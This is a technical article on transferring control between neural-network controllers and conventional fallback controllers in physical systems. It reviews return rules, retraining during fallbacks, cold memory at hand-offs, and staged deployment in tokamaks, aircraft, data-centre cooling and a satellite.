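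This conclusion holds only if the learned controller's first command after a return is also recoverable. Phan and colleagues make this a requirement of their return rule. Damare and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead. If h is the barrier certificate, η the length of a control period and m a whole number greater than 1, the learned controller gets control back when

h ≥ mη|ḣ|

and the plant is certain to stay in its permitted operating range for m periods. The idea is that h will probably stay positive for m periods if it keeps changing at its present rate.

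That rate can change suddenly at the hand-off. For the car heading towards a wall, h is the distance that would be left after a full stop, and it stays constant while the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². A switch that measures ḣ at that moment gets zero and returns control at once. If the learned controller then accelerates while the car is travelling at 20 m/s, h falls at 32 m/s. In the logic that Damare and colleagues describe, the test for a forced fallback applies only when the learned controller already has control, so it would not check that first command. The simplest remedy is to apply the test at the return as well. Damare and colleagues mention a stricter rule that uses the largest possible rate of change, but note that it may leave the fallback in control for longer than desired.

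The plant can stay in the recoverable set without settling, because the learned controller could repeatedly push it to the edge and the fallback could bring it back each time. Jäger and colleagues say that their 2026 design needs no waiting times because one Lyapunov function guarantees stability under any switching within the central region. But they have shown only that this function decreases under the fallback, and nobody has shown that it decreases under the neural network. The robot's safety after the network regains control therefore still depends on the test that forces a switch to the fallback.

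### The Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex Architecture to return control to the learned controller automatically and to correct that controller's network. They describe two return rules. One simulates the learned controller for a fixed number of steps from the current state and returns control if none of its commands would trigger a forced fallback. The other returns control when the plant is far enough from the states that trigger a fallback.

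The rover uses the second rule. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 metres to stop. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, which is the braking distance plus 0.21 metres of clearance. The learned controller gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so that the fallback cannot be forced to take over again in the next four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

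While the fallback has control, the network runs in shadow mode, which means that it computes commands from live data but none of them reaches the plant. Retraining then works as follows:

1. The network proposes a command for the plant's current state, and the system adds some random noise to it so that the network explores alternatives.
2. A simulation predicts the state that the plant would reach one step later.
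3. The command gets a large penalty if it would have triggered the switch. Otherwise it gets a reward for performance.
4. The system adds this example to a pool that already contains the examples from the original training.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the pool to adjust the network.

The system also collects examples while the network has control, but adjusts the network only while the fallback controller is in charge. It never uses the fallback controller's commands as examples, because a network that imitated that controller might no longer outperform it.

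Phan and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated inverted pendulum. They trained some networks with penalties for unrecoverable commands. For others, they replaced each unrecoverable command with a recoverable one and trained on the replacement. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. A likely reason is that training only on corrected commands provides no evidence that the network's original commands were bad.

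In the rover experiment, the network first trained for 5 million steps in a field of 12 obstacles. The rover then made 10,000 runs from random starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 of them. The fallback was in control for 70,974 steps in total, each of which produced one adjustment to the network. The researchers then tested each version of the network without the wrapper, from the same 1,000 starting points.

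| Version of the network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After original training | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| After about 20,000 adjustments | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| After about 50,000 adjustments | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| After about 71,000 adjustments | 8 | 970 | 22 |
| After 3 million more steps of original training | 78 | 879 | 43 |

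Retraining during fallbacks was far more efficient than continuing the original training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to using examples mostly from states near the switching boundary and the rover's current position. The improvement was not steady. After 20,000 adjustments, more runs ran out of time and the average total reward was slightly lower than before retraining. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the table does not show how well the retrained network would do with different obstacles.

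The artificial pancreas had to keep a simulated patient's blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. The researchers deliberately stopped the network's original training early, after 107,000 steps. The network regained control if a simulation of its next ten steps triggered no forced fallback. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the wrapper, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The average total reward rose from 824 to 2,402.

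These gains are large, but the researchers had deliberately made the network poor to begin with. The simulation covered only the insulin that a patient needs between meals, and the controller knew the patient's full state exactly. The paper also reports only 61 adjustments to the network, which is hard to reconcile with 250 forced fallbacks, because the rule adjusts the network at every step of a fallback.

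In both experiments, the system used an accurate model to judge proposed commands. If the model is wrong, the network learns from incorrect judgments. The network also learns to avoid anything that triggers the switch, including safe commands that failed an overcautious test. This makes forced fallbacks rarer but may reduce performance.

### Automatic return or a person's decision

The learned controller loses much less running time when control returns automatically than when an operator has to return it. With a false alarm every 2.8 hours, a fallback that keeps control for 30 seconds after each alarm is in control about 0.3% of the time. If it keeps control for half an hour until an operator responds, it is in control about 15% of the time. Some plants cannot be left under the fallback until a person responds. An artificial pancreas, for example, may turn off its pump while the patient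 is asleep.

A person can consider evidence the monitor lacks, such as ice on a sensor or a valve that someone has just replaced. But this helps only if the person investigates, and an operator who sees 360 false alarms for every real one will probably soon approve each return of control without checking.

Designers can allow a few automatic returns to the learned controller and then require a person's approval. Suppose the third forced fallback within the same hour locks the learned controller out. If false alarms are independent and occur every 2.8 hours on average, they will cause a lockout about once a week. A lasting fault that triggers the switch every ten seconds will cause a lockout in less than a minute.

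### What should have changed before a return

A network with no memory or randomness gives the same command whenever it receives the same measurements, so it will repeat its mistake if the plant returns to the state that caused the forced fallback. Something relevant should therefore change before the network gets control back, and what needs to change depends on why the fallback happened.

If a passing event caused the switch to the conventional controller, such as a pedestrian crossing the path, the learned controller can have control back once the event is over and the plant is well inside the recoverable set. An automatic rule can check both conditions. Simulating the network from the current state is a stronger check than measuring the distance to the set's boundary, because it tests whether the network would soon fail again. The simulation must start from the network's real internal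 memory, if it has any, and it doesn't show what happens after the simulated period.

If the network itself was at fault, engineers should retrain it or keep it out of the conditions in which it failed. A retrained network is a new controller, so the old one's test record doesn't apply. Engineers should test it in the situation that caused the failure and also in situations the old network handled well, since retraining can make a network worse at some of those. Even with no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%.

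After a false alarm, the monitor needs attention and the network does not. Retraining would penalise a command that was safe.

Faults in sensors, actuators or software are the hardest case for an automatic rule, because the fallback may bring the plant back to a healthy state while the fault remains. This may have happened on the real delivery robot, where Jäger and colleagues injected 5 to 10 faults per test into the learned controller's commands. On the gentlest curve, with a half-second prediction, the fallbacks took over 28, 25 and 27 times in the three arrangements. Some of the extra interventions may have been false alarms, but others probably occurred because the switch gave control back once the robot returned to the path, while the fault was still active. A rule that checks only the robot's position and heading cannot prevent this, so the switch also needs to test the faulty part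 or limit how often it gives control back.

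## How does a hand-off upset the learned controller?

A neural network performs well in the situations its training covered, but a hand-off can start it outside them. A conventional controller can usually take over anywhere in the region its engineers designed it for, as long as its memory is up to date, but no one defines such a region for a neural network.

### Unfamiliar starting states

In reinforcement learning, the network's commands largely determine which states it visits. As it improves, it spends nearly all its time in the states that good control produces and gets little training in others. Training also maximizes total reward, and a fault in a rare state barely affects that total. If one step in 10,000 falls in such a state and loses 50 times the usual amount of reward, fixing the fault would reduce the total loss by only about 0.5%.

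A hand-off can make that rare state the normal starting point. Suppose a cooling plant's built-in rules run three chillers at low load, while the learned controller usually runs two at high load. The learned controller then takes over with three chillers running, a state that has hardly occurred since early in its training. If its first command is poor, the plant moves further from the states common in training, and the next command may be worse. Returning control to the learned controller after a forced fallback causes the same problem, because a fallback that brakes or turns off a pump can leave the system in a state that the learned controller would rarely produce.

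Ordinary testing can miss this fault if every run begins from the same starting states as training, because those runs don't show how the learned controller responds to a hand-off.

### Cold memory

Many networks base their commands partly on a memory of earlier events. If that memory is empty or wrong when the network takes control (a "cold memory"), the network can give a bad command even in a familiar state.

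Some networks receive a stack of recent measurements, from which they can work out how fast things are changing. A car that is 100 metres from a wall and approaching it at 20 m/s was 110 metres away half a second ago. If the slot for that earlier measurement is empty at the hand-off and reads zero, the car appears to be moving away from the wall at 200 m/s. If the program instead copies the first measurement into both slots, the car appears to be standing still.

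Other networks receive their own previous command as an input, which helps them avoid sudden changes. Suppose such a network has learned to move a valve by at most 2 percentage points per step. The built-in controller is holding the valve at 70%, but the previous-command input is zero when the network takes over. The network may then command 2%, which would abruptly close the valve almost completely.

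A recurrent network carries a set of internal numbers from each step to the next. Training runs usually begin with these numbers at zero. At a hand-off in the middle of operation, the network may start from zeros with measurements that never occurred alongside zeros in training. The resulting error can last longer than it would in a stack, which holds no old values once new ones have filled it. A recurrent memory that keeps 99% of its content at each step needs about 460 steps to lose 99% of an error, or 46 seconds at ten steps a second.

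Engineers have a formula for setting a PI controller's integral term, but they have none for setting the network's memory because its hundreds of internal numbers have no known meaning.

### Preparing the network

One remedy is to run the network in shadow mode before engagement, so that its memory fills with real measurements. The previous-command input must then hold the command that reached the plant, as in tracking, not the network's own unused command. Even so, the memory records how the plant behaved under another controller, whereas in training it always recorded the results of the network's own commands. Shadow mode also doesn't help when the plant is in a state unlike those in training.

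Engineers can prepare the learned controller for the plant state at hand-off by recording that state at moments when the built-in controller would hand over, then starting training runs from the recordings. If the network has memory, the recordings also need to include the preceding seconds. They cover only conditions that have occurred under the built-in controller, and they go out of date if someone retunes that controller or changes the hand-off time. Starting a simulator from a recorded state may also require quantities that no sensor measures.

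Starting each training run from a random state exposes the network to more states but gives it little practice in each. A plant with six state variables and ten values for each has a million combinations. Many never occur in practice, and some are unrecoverable, so the network can learn nothing useful from them. Training for a very wide range of conditions can also reduce performance in normal ones.

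### The 2022 tokamak experiment

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on the TCV tokamak that used recorded hand-off states. A conventional controller first formed the plasma and held its position and total current. At a preset time, the control system switched to a neural network, which set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

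Every training run in the simulator began at the hand-over. The researchers reconstructed the plasma's state at that moment from an earlier experiment on the machine. They varied the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current profile between runs, within ranges taken from experimental data. The network could not observe these values directly, so it had to learn commands that worked across those ranges. The simulated sensors and power supplies had realistic delays and errors.

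The control network's commands depended only on the current measurements and targets, so it had no memory to build up after a hand-off. Training also used a second, recurrent network, called the critic, to estimate future rewards. The researchers transferred only the control network to the tokamak, where it ran without further training.

In the main demonstration, the network took over at 0.0872 seconds, when the plasma had a simple, nearly round shape. It stabilised the current at 110 kiloamperes, raised it to 150, stretched the plasma and moved it 10 centimetres. It then created a magnetic crossing point, returned the plasma to the shape it had at the hand-over and lowered the current for shutdown. From 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, well within the researchers' goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres.

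This is strong evidence that the network could take over and keep control, but weaker evidence that the hand-over was smooth, because the error figures leave out the first 0.0128 seconds, or 128 control steps. The researchers also made the task easier by handing over at a fixed time and in a calm plasma. A forced fallback or a return in the middle of a discharge would start from less predictable states.

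The same method worked for a more unusual hand-over, with two separate plasmas in the tokamak at once. The researchers changed the simulated starting state to match and varied the initial currents in some of the coils. The network kept both plasmas stable for the full 0.2-second test.

### What the 2023 follow-up changed

Because the network had no memory, it could leave a small, lasting error, like a PID controller without its integral term. Degrave and colleagues suggested a recurrent network as a remedy, but warned that it might adapt too closely to the simulator.

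Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) used a simpler remedy in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. They gave the network an extra input, the average error in plasma current since the start of the run. In simulation, this greatly reduced the lasting error in current, though the shape error rose slightly.

The new input is a form of memory, so it needs the right value at the hand-over. Training runs and the average both begin at that moment. Suppose engineers instead started the average 0.45 seconds earlier, while the conventional controller was making an error of 2 kiloamperes. Even if the network removed the error immediately at the hand-over, the input would still be 1 kiloampere 0.45 seconds later.

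Tracey and colleagues also started some training runs partway through the discharge, from plasma states they had calculated separately. Otherwise, the network had to get through the early stages before it could practise the later ones, and simulating a one-second discharge took about five hours. Splitting the discharge into three parts cut the time the network needed to reach 96% of the maximum reward from 40 hours to about 10.

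The calculation left out some electrical effects, so these starting states did not exactly match those the network would have reached on its own. The network might also have learned to drive the coil currents too hard at the end of one part, because they reset at the start of the next. The researchers saw no sign of this in simulation or in a test on the tokamak. They attribute this to the runs that still covered the whole discharge. A network can evidently learn from starting states it did not produce, although one test on the machine is limited evidence.

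In two other types of test, the network took over at 0.45 seconds. The first only required it to hold the existing plasma for one second. A stricter reward for accuracy cut the shape error in simulation from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres. But on the tokamak, the network trained with the stricter reward had an error of 0.86 centimetres, against 0.70 without it. Both did better than an older network, which had an error of 1.21 centimetres. The strictly trained network's error was small at first and grew later, and the researchers suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. If so, the problem came from the plasma's properties and not from its state at the hand-over.

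The second test was to bring two magnetic crossing points close together. The network placed them with an average error of 1.74 centimetres, compared with 3.66 in the 2022 experiment, but lost control of the plasma 0.58 seconds after the hand-over. Growing vertical oscillations preceded the loss. The hand-over is unlikely to have caused the loss directly, given the long interval between them, but it remains a possible cause.

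### Taking over an aircraft in flight

A person can also hand over control to a network. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a network to fly a small aircraft into a target drone. A camera detects the target, a filter estimates its position and speed, and the network sets the throttle and control surfaces. The network receives data from the present moment, half a second ago and one second ago, and each of these three sets includes the previous command. Training runs began in nearly steady flight, while in the real tests a pilot aimed the aircraft at the target and then switched the network on.

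In the first successful tests, software drew a stationary virtual target into the camera image. The aircraft flew through it in five of six attempts. In the second attempt, the throttle dropped as soon as the network took control and returned to full after 0.7 seconds. In the third, the throttle stayed low for longer, and the aircraft turned away about 70 metres from the target.

The researchers think the network had lost the target during the longer drop, because it also reduced throttle in simulation when it had lost the target for some time. They could not confirm this because they had not recorded the filter's estimate on that flight. They also do not establish what caused the 0.7-second drop. Cold memory is a plausible explanation, because data from before the hand-off stayed in the stack for a second. The stack was probably not empty, since the network had been running in the background,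 but it may have held measurements of the pilot's flying, which could differ from anything in training. Alternatively, the filter's estimate may still have been settling.

The researchers are more definite about another memory fault. An earlier version of the network received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In flight, the network ran continuously in the background, the usual cure for cold memory, while the pilot switched its authority on and off. As a result, the elapsed time soon grew far beyond its training range and made the aircraft's behaviour unpredictable. The researchers removed the input, which had added nothing useful to the network's decisions.

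The data rate also mattered. The network had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second but received only 10 to 20 in early flights. Such a change can distort a stack of past measurements spaced by steps instead of seconds. At 50 updates a second, a measurement from 25 steps ago is half a second old, but at 10 updates a second it is 2.5 seconds old.

Training and flight also differed in how an engagement ended. Training runs stopped when the aircraft reached the target, but in flight the network stayed in control. After the aircraft passed the virtual target, the network turned it sharply to bring the target back into view. A planned hand-off back to the pilot would have avoided this.

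In later tests, the aircraft came within 3 metres of a moving virtual target in four of eight attempts. The crew stopped two other attempts because the aircraft steered away, probably after the filter produced a position far outside the training range. Against a real drone, three of six attempts succeeded. In one of the failures, the pilot engaged the network while the camera was tracking a bird or another aircraft. A check before engagement should therefore cover the network's inputs as well as the state of the plant.

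### Training with the wrapper active

One way to prepare the network for forced fallbacks and returns is to include the wrapper in training, so that the network also trains on the states the fallback leaves behind. But the network may then learn to rely on the wrapper's corrections.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, examined this by adding and removing parts of the training set-up. They trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, using 88 set-ups with ten random starting points each. Some networks trained without a wrapper, with or without a penalty for breaking safety limits. Others trained inside a wrapper, with or without a penalty each time it intervened. After training, they tested each network 100 times with the wrapper on and 100 times with it off.

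The table shows the results for a wrapper that simulates the fallback to decide when to switch. The networks were trained with PPO, which updates a network from its own latest behaviour.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with wrapper on | Success with wrapper off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
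| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks sometimes become dependent on the wrapper, partly by chance, because the outcome varied with the random starting point. A penalty makes dependence less likely but did not always prevent it in two-dimensional docking. The researchers left the effect of the penalty's size for later work.

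A hand-off probably upsets the learned controller through its training data. When the wrapper overrides an unsafe command and the network receives no penalty, the data pair the network's command with the safe result of the fallback's command, so they contain no evidence that the network's command was dangerous.

Success rates can conceal how much a network relies on its wrapper. In two-dimensional docking with a different wrapper, which compares the spacecraft's state with a recoverable set defined in advance, networks trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the wrapper on and 83% with it off. But the wrapper intervened in 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the spacecraft broke a safety limit about 155 times in 230 steps. When networks were trained with a penalty, interventions fell to about one per run, as did violations with the wrapper off. Networks trained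 with neither a wrapper nor a penalty broke the limits about 132 times per run, which suggests that the wrapper allowed the unsafe behaviour to continue but didn't cause it.

Replacing the network's unsafe commands in the training data with the wrapper's corrections gave worse results. In the same docking task, networks trained this way never docked, and the wrapper intervened at almost every step. Networks trained on replaced commands also failed in the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues.

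In all the experiments, training with a penalty but no wrapper was among the best choices. The researchers recommend a wrapper with a penalty when training itself must be safe, for example on real hardware. They prefer a switch to a filter during training because a switch acts only at the last moment, which leaves the network more freedom to explore.

### Does dependence matter if the wrapper stays on?

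In the docking example, the unpenalised networks finished in half as many steps as the penalised ones but relied entirely on the wrapper for safety. If the wrapper's speed sensor failed, nothing else would restrain the spacecraft. The frequent interventions would also cause wear and bumps in a real machine. An engineer might still accept a dependent network, since the wrapper will always be there in service.

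Later studies make a stronger case for training with the wrapper. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that a safety filter prevented violations during training, sped up learning, improved final performance and reduced chattering. These performance gains apply to the system with its filter on, so they do not contradict the drop that Hamilton and colleagues found with the wrapper off. A filter changes how the plant responds to the network's commands, and a network trained without one has to handle that change for the first time after deployment.

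*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in service, so that the network learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the network through its filter, with no safety term in the reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that training through a filter need not lower the best performance a network can reach, though real training may not reach it.

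*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) combines a wrapper with a large penalty for each intervention. Its network chooses both a command and how long to hold it, and longer holds reduce communication. The network also receives an input indicating whether the wrapper intervened at the previous step, which gives it some warning that another controller has just been in command.

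In simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simple quadrotor, removing the wrapper and the penalty shortened the average hold by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. The cart and quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. Because the researchers removed both together, the results do not show how much each contributed. In a more detailed quadrotor simulation, removing both left the hold time about the same but roughly doubled the tilt errors.

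Studies differ on which learning method suits a wrapper. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more than SAC, which reuses stored data and favours unexplored actions. But they used docking rewards designed for PPO, and SAC rarely docked in any set-up. Haroon and colleagues found the opposite on their pendulum. SAC and another method that reuses stored data worked well, while PPO either updated as often as possible or repeatedly triggered the wrapper.

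A sensible default is therefore to penalize interventions during training, then test the network in simulation with the wrapper both on and off. A network trained with a wrapper may need retraining if engineers later tighten a limit or retune the fallback, because either change alters the system the network learned to control.

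## How is control transferred in phases?

Engineers rarely give a learned controller full control at once. They start with arrangements in which its mistakes can do little harm, and they give it more authority as evidence builds up. The usual order is:

1. A learning system designs a plan in advance, and a conventional controller follows it.
2. The learned controller runs in shadow mode.
3. The learned controller recommends actions, and a person decides whether to carry them out.
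4. The learned controller runs the plant directly, within narrow limits.
5. Engineers widen the limits.

Not every project can use all five phases. Nobody could carry out advice for a plasma that needs 10,000 commands a second, for example.

Each phase needs a condition for stepping back to an earlier one. Unlike a forced fallback, a step back keeps the learned controller in the earlier phase until engineers find out what went wrong.

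### Plans made in advance

In the most cautious phase, no learned component reacts to the plant while it runs. Engineers can inspect the whole plan before a conventional controller carries it out.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, 2025) used this approach to end pulses on the TCV tokamak. At the end of a pulse, operators ramp down the plasma's current and stored energy, which often pushes the plasma towards instabilities that can cause a disruption. The team trained a simulator, part physics and part neural network, on 311 past pulses, only five of which came close to the demanding conditions of the experiment. They then used reinforcement learning to search for a plan that worked across many simulated ramp-downs with different starting states and errors. The network that produced the plan had time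 as its only input, so its output was a fixed schedule for the plasma's current, heating, size and shape. They programmed this schedule into TCV's existing control system.

The standard ramp-down had disrupted twice, at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules. The first learned plan reached the targets of 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules before the plasma disrupted, but an old software fault impaired shape control. The team used the next two pulses to work on that fault. The fourth pulse disrupted because the plan was too sensitive to small errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall. The team added such errors to the simulator and made a new plan, and the remaining five pulses all ended at low current and energy. The last two started from a current about 20% higher, for which TCV had no ramp-down data.

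The fall in stored energy at the end of the pulse was statistically significant compared with five earlier pulses. The fall in current was significant only when the two debugging pulses were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's condition changes over time. They add that a human expert with the same simulator might find similar plans, so the simulator may explain more of the result than reinforcement learning does.

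Success in this phase shows that the plan works when conventional controllers follow it with their usual errors. It does not show how a learned controller would react to unexpected events, because a fixed plan cannot react. If the plant behaves differently from the prediction, engineers should return to the simulator before the next attempt. The TCV team retrained its model and revised its plans four times during the experiment.

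### What shadow mode cannot show

Shadow mode tests the learned controller on live data. Engineers can check whether measurements arrive in the right units and whether commands are ready on time and within their limits. They can also count how often the monitor would have rejected a command.

But shadow mode cannot show how the plant responds to the learned controller's commands, because the plant never receives them. With the feedback loop open, a learned controller that would destabilize the plant can look harmless.

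Suppose a correction of one unit removes one unit of error. The built-in controller corrects 80% of the error at each step, so an error of 1 falls to 0.2 and then to 0.04. The learned controller commands a correction of 2.2 times the error. In shadow mode its commands are 2.2, 0.44 and 0.088, which look like a firm correction that fades as the plant settles. With the learned controller in charge, each step would multiply the error by 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, so the error would go from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and keep growing in magnitude.

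An engineer who knew how the plant responds to commands could work this out from the shadow data. The evidence would then come from a model of the plant, and a model built from past data is reliable only near the commands the built-in controller has given. If a cooling plant's built-in controller never runs the pumps below 50%, the past data doesn't include what happens at 40%.

A learned controller that always issues the same commands as the built-in one offers no benefit, but when their commands differ, comparing them does not show which controller is better. Engineers should still send the learned controller back to simulation if its commands arrive late, break limits or would plainly endanger the plant.

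### Advice that a person carries out

When a person carries out the learned controller's advice, the plant responds to the controller's choices, but the person can reject a bad one. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an advisory system that DeepMind and Google developed in 2016 for cooling Google's data centres. The operators learned new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked for similar savings without the manual work. The later system controls the cooling directly and acts every five minutes.

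When a learned controller only advises operators, its results provide limited evidence of how it would perform in direct control. Suppose operators carry out 80 of its 100 recommendations and reject the 20 that look dangerous. Even if all 80 work well, those results don't show what the other 20 would have done, and a direct controller would have sent them to the plant. Operators also act slowly. If they make one change an hour, the plant can settle between changes, and a fault that appears only under rapid commands stays hidden.

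A rise in rejected recommendations is a reason to return to shadow mode. Habitually approving every recommendation without checking it is another, because the learned controller then has direct control in practice, possibly without a monitor.

### Direct control in Google's data centres

Direct control is the first phase that tests the complete feedback loop. Google announced in August 2018 that a learned controller was running the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the actions that should use the least energy within the safety constraints, and a local control system checks them before carrying them out.

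Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints;
- an automatic move to a "neutral state" after a violation;
- smooth transfers, so that this move causes no sudden change;
- two checks on every action, one in the cloud against the operators' list of constraints and one by the local control system against its own;
- constant communication between the cloud and the data centre;
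- an estimate of the system's confidence in each possible action, which rules out those with low confidence;
- conventional rules that take over when the learned controller gives up control;
- a human override that is always available.

Most of these safeguards are parts of a wrapper. The local check matters most, because it can stop a bad action even if everything in the cloud is wrong. The confidence estimate is less independent, because it belongs to the learned system and can share its errors. The same is true of the discarding step in the later cooling controller of Luo and colleagues. Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state or report how often any safeguard acted, so their account is evidence of a careful design but not of how well it works.

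Google kept the controller within a narrower range than the plant could use, giving up some energy savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Google reported that the energy needed for each unit of cooling had improved on past performance by 12% when direct control began and by about 30% nine months later. These percentages do not apply to a data centre's total electricity use.

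Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to training data, which rose from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. That is plausible, but a comparison with past performance cannot rule out other causes, such as weather or equipment changes. One operator said the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water, so the season probably contributed. The company's graph also plots a trailing twelve-month average. If that average includes months before direct control began, it would rise for a while even if the gain were constant. The later trials in commercial buildings alternated controllers daily, which allows a fairer comparison, and found smaller savings of 9% and 13%.

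### A learned controller in orbit

The first limits can be tight, as in one satellite experiment. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network that turns InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to face a chosen direction by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. The network was trained entirely in simulation and then controlled the satellite directly, without a shadow or advice phase.

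They first engaged the network on 30 October 2025, by live command from the ground. It brought the satellite to within 1° of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The wheels can reach 16,400 revolutions per minute, but for this test they limited them to 1,000 on two axes and 500 on the third. They soon raised these limits to 1,500 and 700. They also trained the network further to avoid turning the satellite faster than 10° per second.

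Contacts with the ground lasted at most about 12 minutes. Once the satellite could run stored lists of commands, the network worked without supervision from the ground for up to 15 minutes at a time. A separate monitor would shut it off if, for example, the satellite turned faster than 20° per second. The fallback was to send no commands, which is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. An operator would then have had to reset the system before another experiment.

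In December, the researchers gave the network and the satellite's built-in controller the same lists of turns. A turn counted as successful if the satellite stayed within 1° of the target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| Test | Controller | Successful turns | Time to settle in successful turns | Tolerance needed for every turn to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated turn | Learned | 7 of 7 | 44–96 s | 1° |
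| Repeated turn | Built-in | 3 of 7 | 66–74 s | 1.8° |
| Varied turns | Learned | 6 of 6 | 52–124 s | 1° |
| Varied turns | Built-in | 2 of 6 | 78–134 s | 2.0° |

Djebko and colleagues present the built-in controller as a reference, not a competitor. Its designers tuned it by hand for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17°, and nobody retuned it after launch. The results therefore don't show that a learned controller beats a well-tuned conventional one. The built-in controller also moved the satellite more smoothly. Both results rely on the satellite's own motion sensor, with no outside measurement to check them.

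The flight also revealed faults that the simulation had left out. The wheels could take up to 20 seconds to respond after the satellite turned them on, and they sometimes stuck at low speeds. In the repeated test, the network took 66 seconds on average to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. The network still worked despite these faults, but this could only be shown by giving it direct control.

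The monitor never had to intervene. This is good evidence about the network's behaviour within those limits, but it means the experiments did not test a forced fallback. In this phase, engineers should return to the previous phase if they can't find the cause of a forced fallback, or if fallbacks occur more often than earlier tests suggested.

### NASA's F-15 tests

Two decades earlier, NASA had introduced neural networks in stages into the controls of an F-15 research aircraft. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes flights completed in April 1999 with a network fully trained beforehand. The network only supplied estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics to another controller, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional mode.

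*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes 2006 tests of the next networks, which learned during flight and corrected a controller's commands to make up for simulated damage. NASA had planned to test the software on the ground before flying it in a limited range of conditions. The team gave up supersonic tests because of design difficulties and limited resources, and stayed between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. It flew only manoeuvres whose predicted loads were no more than 70% of the airframe's design limit. Engaging the network with a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses. The control room approved each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards.

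The first design for the monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional controller when a quantity such as acceleration or roll rate passed a fixed limit, but this could be too late. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a fault in which the network suddenly commanded a hard pitch upwards. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft had already left the recoverable set, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

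The engineers added a "floating limiter" that places a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the aircraft's control surfaces allow. The window moves slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches its edge. The limiter then slows the command and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. In the same simulated fault, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

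*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) reports mixed results from flights in which software froze one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The networks generally improved the pitch response, but they also made the aircraft prone to rolling oscillations as the pilot tried to correct its path. With two of the three failure sizes, one pilot rated sideways tracking at 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The networks did not correct this because the designers had set them to ignore small errors, and the roll errors were small enough to be ignored.

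The pilots were learning too. One pilot's rating for fine control with a frozen surface improved from 5 on the first attempt to 3 on a later one, both without help from the networks. If he had used the networks only on the later attempt, engineers might have credited them with an improvement that came from practice. The same mistake is possible whenever people work alongside a learned controller for months, so engineers should alternate between tests with and without it.

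Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that the only safety disengagements in flight followed very aggressive movements by the pilot. The evidence that the limiter would catch a faulty network therefore came from simulation. Researchers have since tested learning controllers on other kinds of aircraft. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports flights with aircraft in the European certification category for large aeroplanes.

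### Widening the limits

Good results within narrow limits don't show that wider limits are safe, because a small change can have a large effect. Driving 10% faster adds 21% to a car's braking distance, and the effect can be much steeper in fusion. Wang and colleagues cite a campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, where raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

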